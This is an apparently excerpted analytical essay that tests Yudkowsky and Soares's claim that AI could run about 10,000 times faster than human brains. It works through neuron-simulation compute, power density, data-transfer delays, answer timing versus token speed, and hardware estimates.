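The larger figure is the number of operations needed to advance 7,000 separate copies of the block together. With the correct figure, the arithmetic takes a tenth of a microsecond, and reading the 49 million strengths from memory takes about 15 microseconds. If starting the operation adds another 4.5 microseconds, as on the A100, the H100 is about 500 times faster than the neurons. The correction multiplies the speedup by 50 and shows that the H100's speed is limited by reading memory rather than by arithmetic.

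### The cost of reproducing one neuron

The comparisons so far have treated the neuron as only adding up weighted inputs. A harder test comes from the work of Beniaguev, Segev and London, who used artificial networks in 2021 to imitate a detailed model of a rat's cortical cell. Their main network has seven layers and 9.2 million adjustable parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, though it performs nearly as well with four layers. The network makes one prediction for every millisecond of the cell's activity.

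If the 9.2 million numbers were spread evenly over seven layers of 128 units, each unit would have about 10,000 inputs. A unit can multiply all its inputs at once and then add the results in 14 rounds, so one prediction requires

7 × (1 + 14) = 105 operations in sequence

At one operation per tick of a 1-gigahertz clock, the network simulates a millisecond of the cell's activity in 105 nanoseconds, a speedup of about 9,500. It performs 1,050 operations in sequence for the 10 milliseconds that Yudkowsky and Soares allow for each spike. This almost exactly matches their allowance, which holds up surprisingly well as a guess about serial depth, even with the decision to fire included. Multiplications and additions often take about four ticks each on real chips, which would reduce the speedup to around 2,400.

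Simulating one neuron for a millisecond takes 9.2 million multiplications and as many additions, or 18 billion FLOP/s in real time. For 86 billion neurons, the total is 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Matching the speed of a brain would therefore take 1.6 million H100s running at full capacity, and running 10,000 times faster would take 16 billion.

Those figures are probably far too high, because they assume a network with 9.2 million adjustable numbers, and a much smaller one can work. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same cell model with fewer than 10,000 by giving their artificial neuron internal memories that fade at different speeds. At that size, a whole brain would need about 1,700 H100s to run at normal speed and 17 million to run 10,000 times faster.

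Human cells may take more computation to imitate than rat cells. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares networks of different depths and finds that every one predicts a human cell less accurately than a rat cell. The human cell has a larger dendritic tree, and some of its synapses respond more steeply to changes in voltage. The 2021 study needed a deep network mainly because of this type of synapse. When the team removed these synapses from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

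A copy of a particular brain might have to reproduce all this, but an AI system that reaches the same answers in its own way does not. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing mainly about the second kind of system. For such systems, the computation needed to simulate a neuron is only a rough guide, because nobody knows how many artificial units it takes to do what one neuron does.

### Power density and the movement of data

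In a comment on Erdil's post, one defender of the passage argued from heat instead, estimating that a processor gives off 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre of silicon, compared with 0.01 for a brain. The defender reasoned that chips are near the limits of what materials can withstand and brains are nowhere near them, so the brain's computation should run at least thousands of times faster in silicon. In the later exchange, the defender put the gap at about 10,000 and thought it no coincidence that clock rates gave the same figure.

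The match depends on measuring the bare silicon. A brain's volume includes its wiring and blood vessels, so the fair comparison is with a chip together with its wiring and cooling. Nvidia's liquid-cooled rack of 2024 gives off about 0.08 watts per cubic centimetre, only four or five times as much as a brain. Heat per unit of volume is also a poor guide to latency, because a chip can use its power for many slow tasks as easily as for one fast one. The argument is right that machines have an advantage in power, since their owners can give them as much as they can afford to supply and remove as heat, while a brain is limited to 20 watts.

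Harms thought the book had neglected a bigger bottleneck, the time it takes to move information. He added that this bottleneck is worse for brains, because nerves conduct much more slowly than wires. He was right about both, but travel along the wires accounts for very little of the delay. A signal crosses a two-metre rack in about 13 nanoseconds, while the Groq machine takes 291 microseconds per token. Nearly all the rest of that time is spent on reading, calculating and coordinating, which engineers have kept shortening. One participant who had called the book's claim "utterly false" withdrew the objection during the exchange.

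### Timing answers instead of tokens

Tokens per second is a poor measure of thinking speed because it ignores quality. A program can write random tokens almost as fast as a chip can send them. Erdil observed that better models tend to write more slowly, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5, and that a calculator would think faster than either if output speed were the only measure.

One of Erdil's readers proposed comparing how long two systems take to do the same task, and making no comparison when one of them can't do it. The reader thought the models of 2024 were already 10 to 100 times faster than people on tasks that both could do. Erdil objected that the result depends on the choice of tasks. This is also true when comparing two people, and the time to a good answer is what matters to anyone waiting for one.

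A machine can do a task as well as a person and still take longer. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems but needed up to three days for some of them, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, although clock rates had hardly changed, the company's new system solved five problems within the contestants' time limit.

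The leaderboard shows that token speed and answering time are only loosely connected. At its highest effort setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 writes 94 tokens per second but takes 627 seconds to begin its answer, according to Artificial Analysis. If it reasons at the same speed, it writes about 59,000 tokens before answering. At the lowest setting, it writes 78 tokens per second and begins after 11 seconds, 57 times sooner, though the answer is often worse.

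Generating tokens faster brings answers sooner, but by less than the token speeds suggest. Er reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on Cerebras hardware, generates tokens 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol finished the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam seven times as fast, taking 11 hours and 11 minutes against 78 hours and 27 minutes for Fable 5. The two models may have written different amounts, which could be one reason the ratio was 7 rather than 11. On a set of office tasks, the same model finished 5.6 times as fast in its fast mode as in its normal one. Cerebras, which sells the hardware, ran all these tests and did not time any people.

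Agents that use tools also have to wait for those tools. Nvidia describes a coding agent that writes 5,000 tokens in one step, and says the most popular agents write about 60 tokens per second. The table also includes a person typing the same text, about 3,750 words, at one word per second, and adds a minute of software tests to every case.

| | Writing only | Times faster than the person | With a minute of tests | Times faster than the person |
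|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 62.5 minutes | 1 | 63.5 minutes | 1 |
| Agent at 60 tokens per second | 83 seconds | 45 | 143 seconds | 27 |
| Agent at 3,431 tokens per second | 1.5 seconds | 2,600 | 61.5 seconds | 62 |

The person would really need much longer, because programmers spend more time thinking than typing. The agent might lose some of its lead by making mistakes and starting again.

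In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave seven research-engineering tasks to 61 human experts and to AI agents based on the models of the time. The best agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than the experts. With two hours per task, the agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents made each attempt quickly but gained less from further attempts, so whether they were "faster" depended on how good the result had to be. Agents have improved greatly since then and those crossover times are out of date, but a single speed ratio still cannot describe an agent.

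### A weak inference and a plausible conclusion

Erdil was right that clock rates are a poor guide to the speed of AI. Chips with clocks of one or two gigahertz generate from 50 to several thousand tokens per second, depending on where they store the model and how they exchange results. The allowance of 1,000 operations does not fix the inference, because it covers only the chain of steps inside one neuron's calculation. A large part of the delay in real machines comes between calculations, when data have to arrive from elsewhere.

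His own conclusion has held up less well. Current models answer many questions in seconds that would take a knowledgeable person minutes or hours, and it is reasonable to say they think faster in those cases. His bound applied to the economical use of one kind of chip.

The Taalas chip allows a rough estimate of whether existing technology could reach 10,000. A model with a trillion parameters, built the same way, would need about 125 such chips. If it had 100 layers that each took 1.8 microseconds, and each transfer between chips took a microsecond, a token would take about 305 microseconds, or 3,300 tokens per second. People speak at about 150 words per minute, or 3.3 tokens per second, so the machine would express its reasoning in words about a thousand times faster than a person can talk. Larger models have wider layers, which would slow it down somewhat, while guessing several tokens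 ahead would speed it up.

A thousandfold speedup in this limited sense therefore looks achievable with present-day manufacturing. A 10,000-fold speedup would take a further tenfold improvement, which no known law of physics rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion is plausible as a claim about what machines could eventually do, but as a probable minimum for existing hardware it is about ten times higher than this estimate supports. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 750 tokens per second, writes about 225 times faster than people speak.
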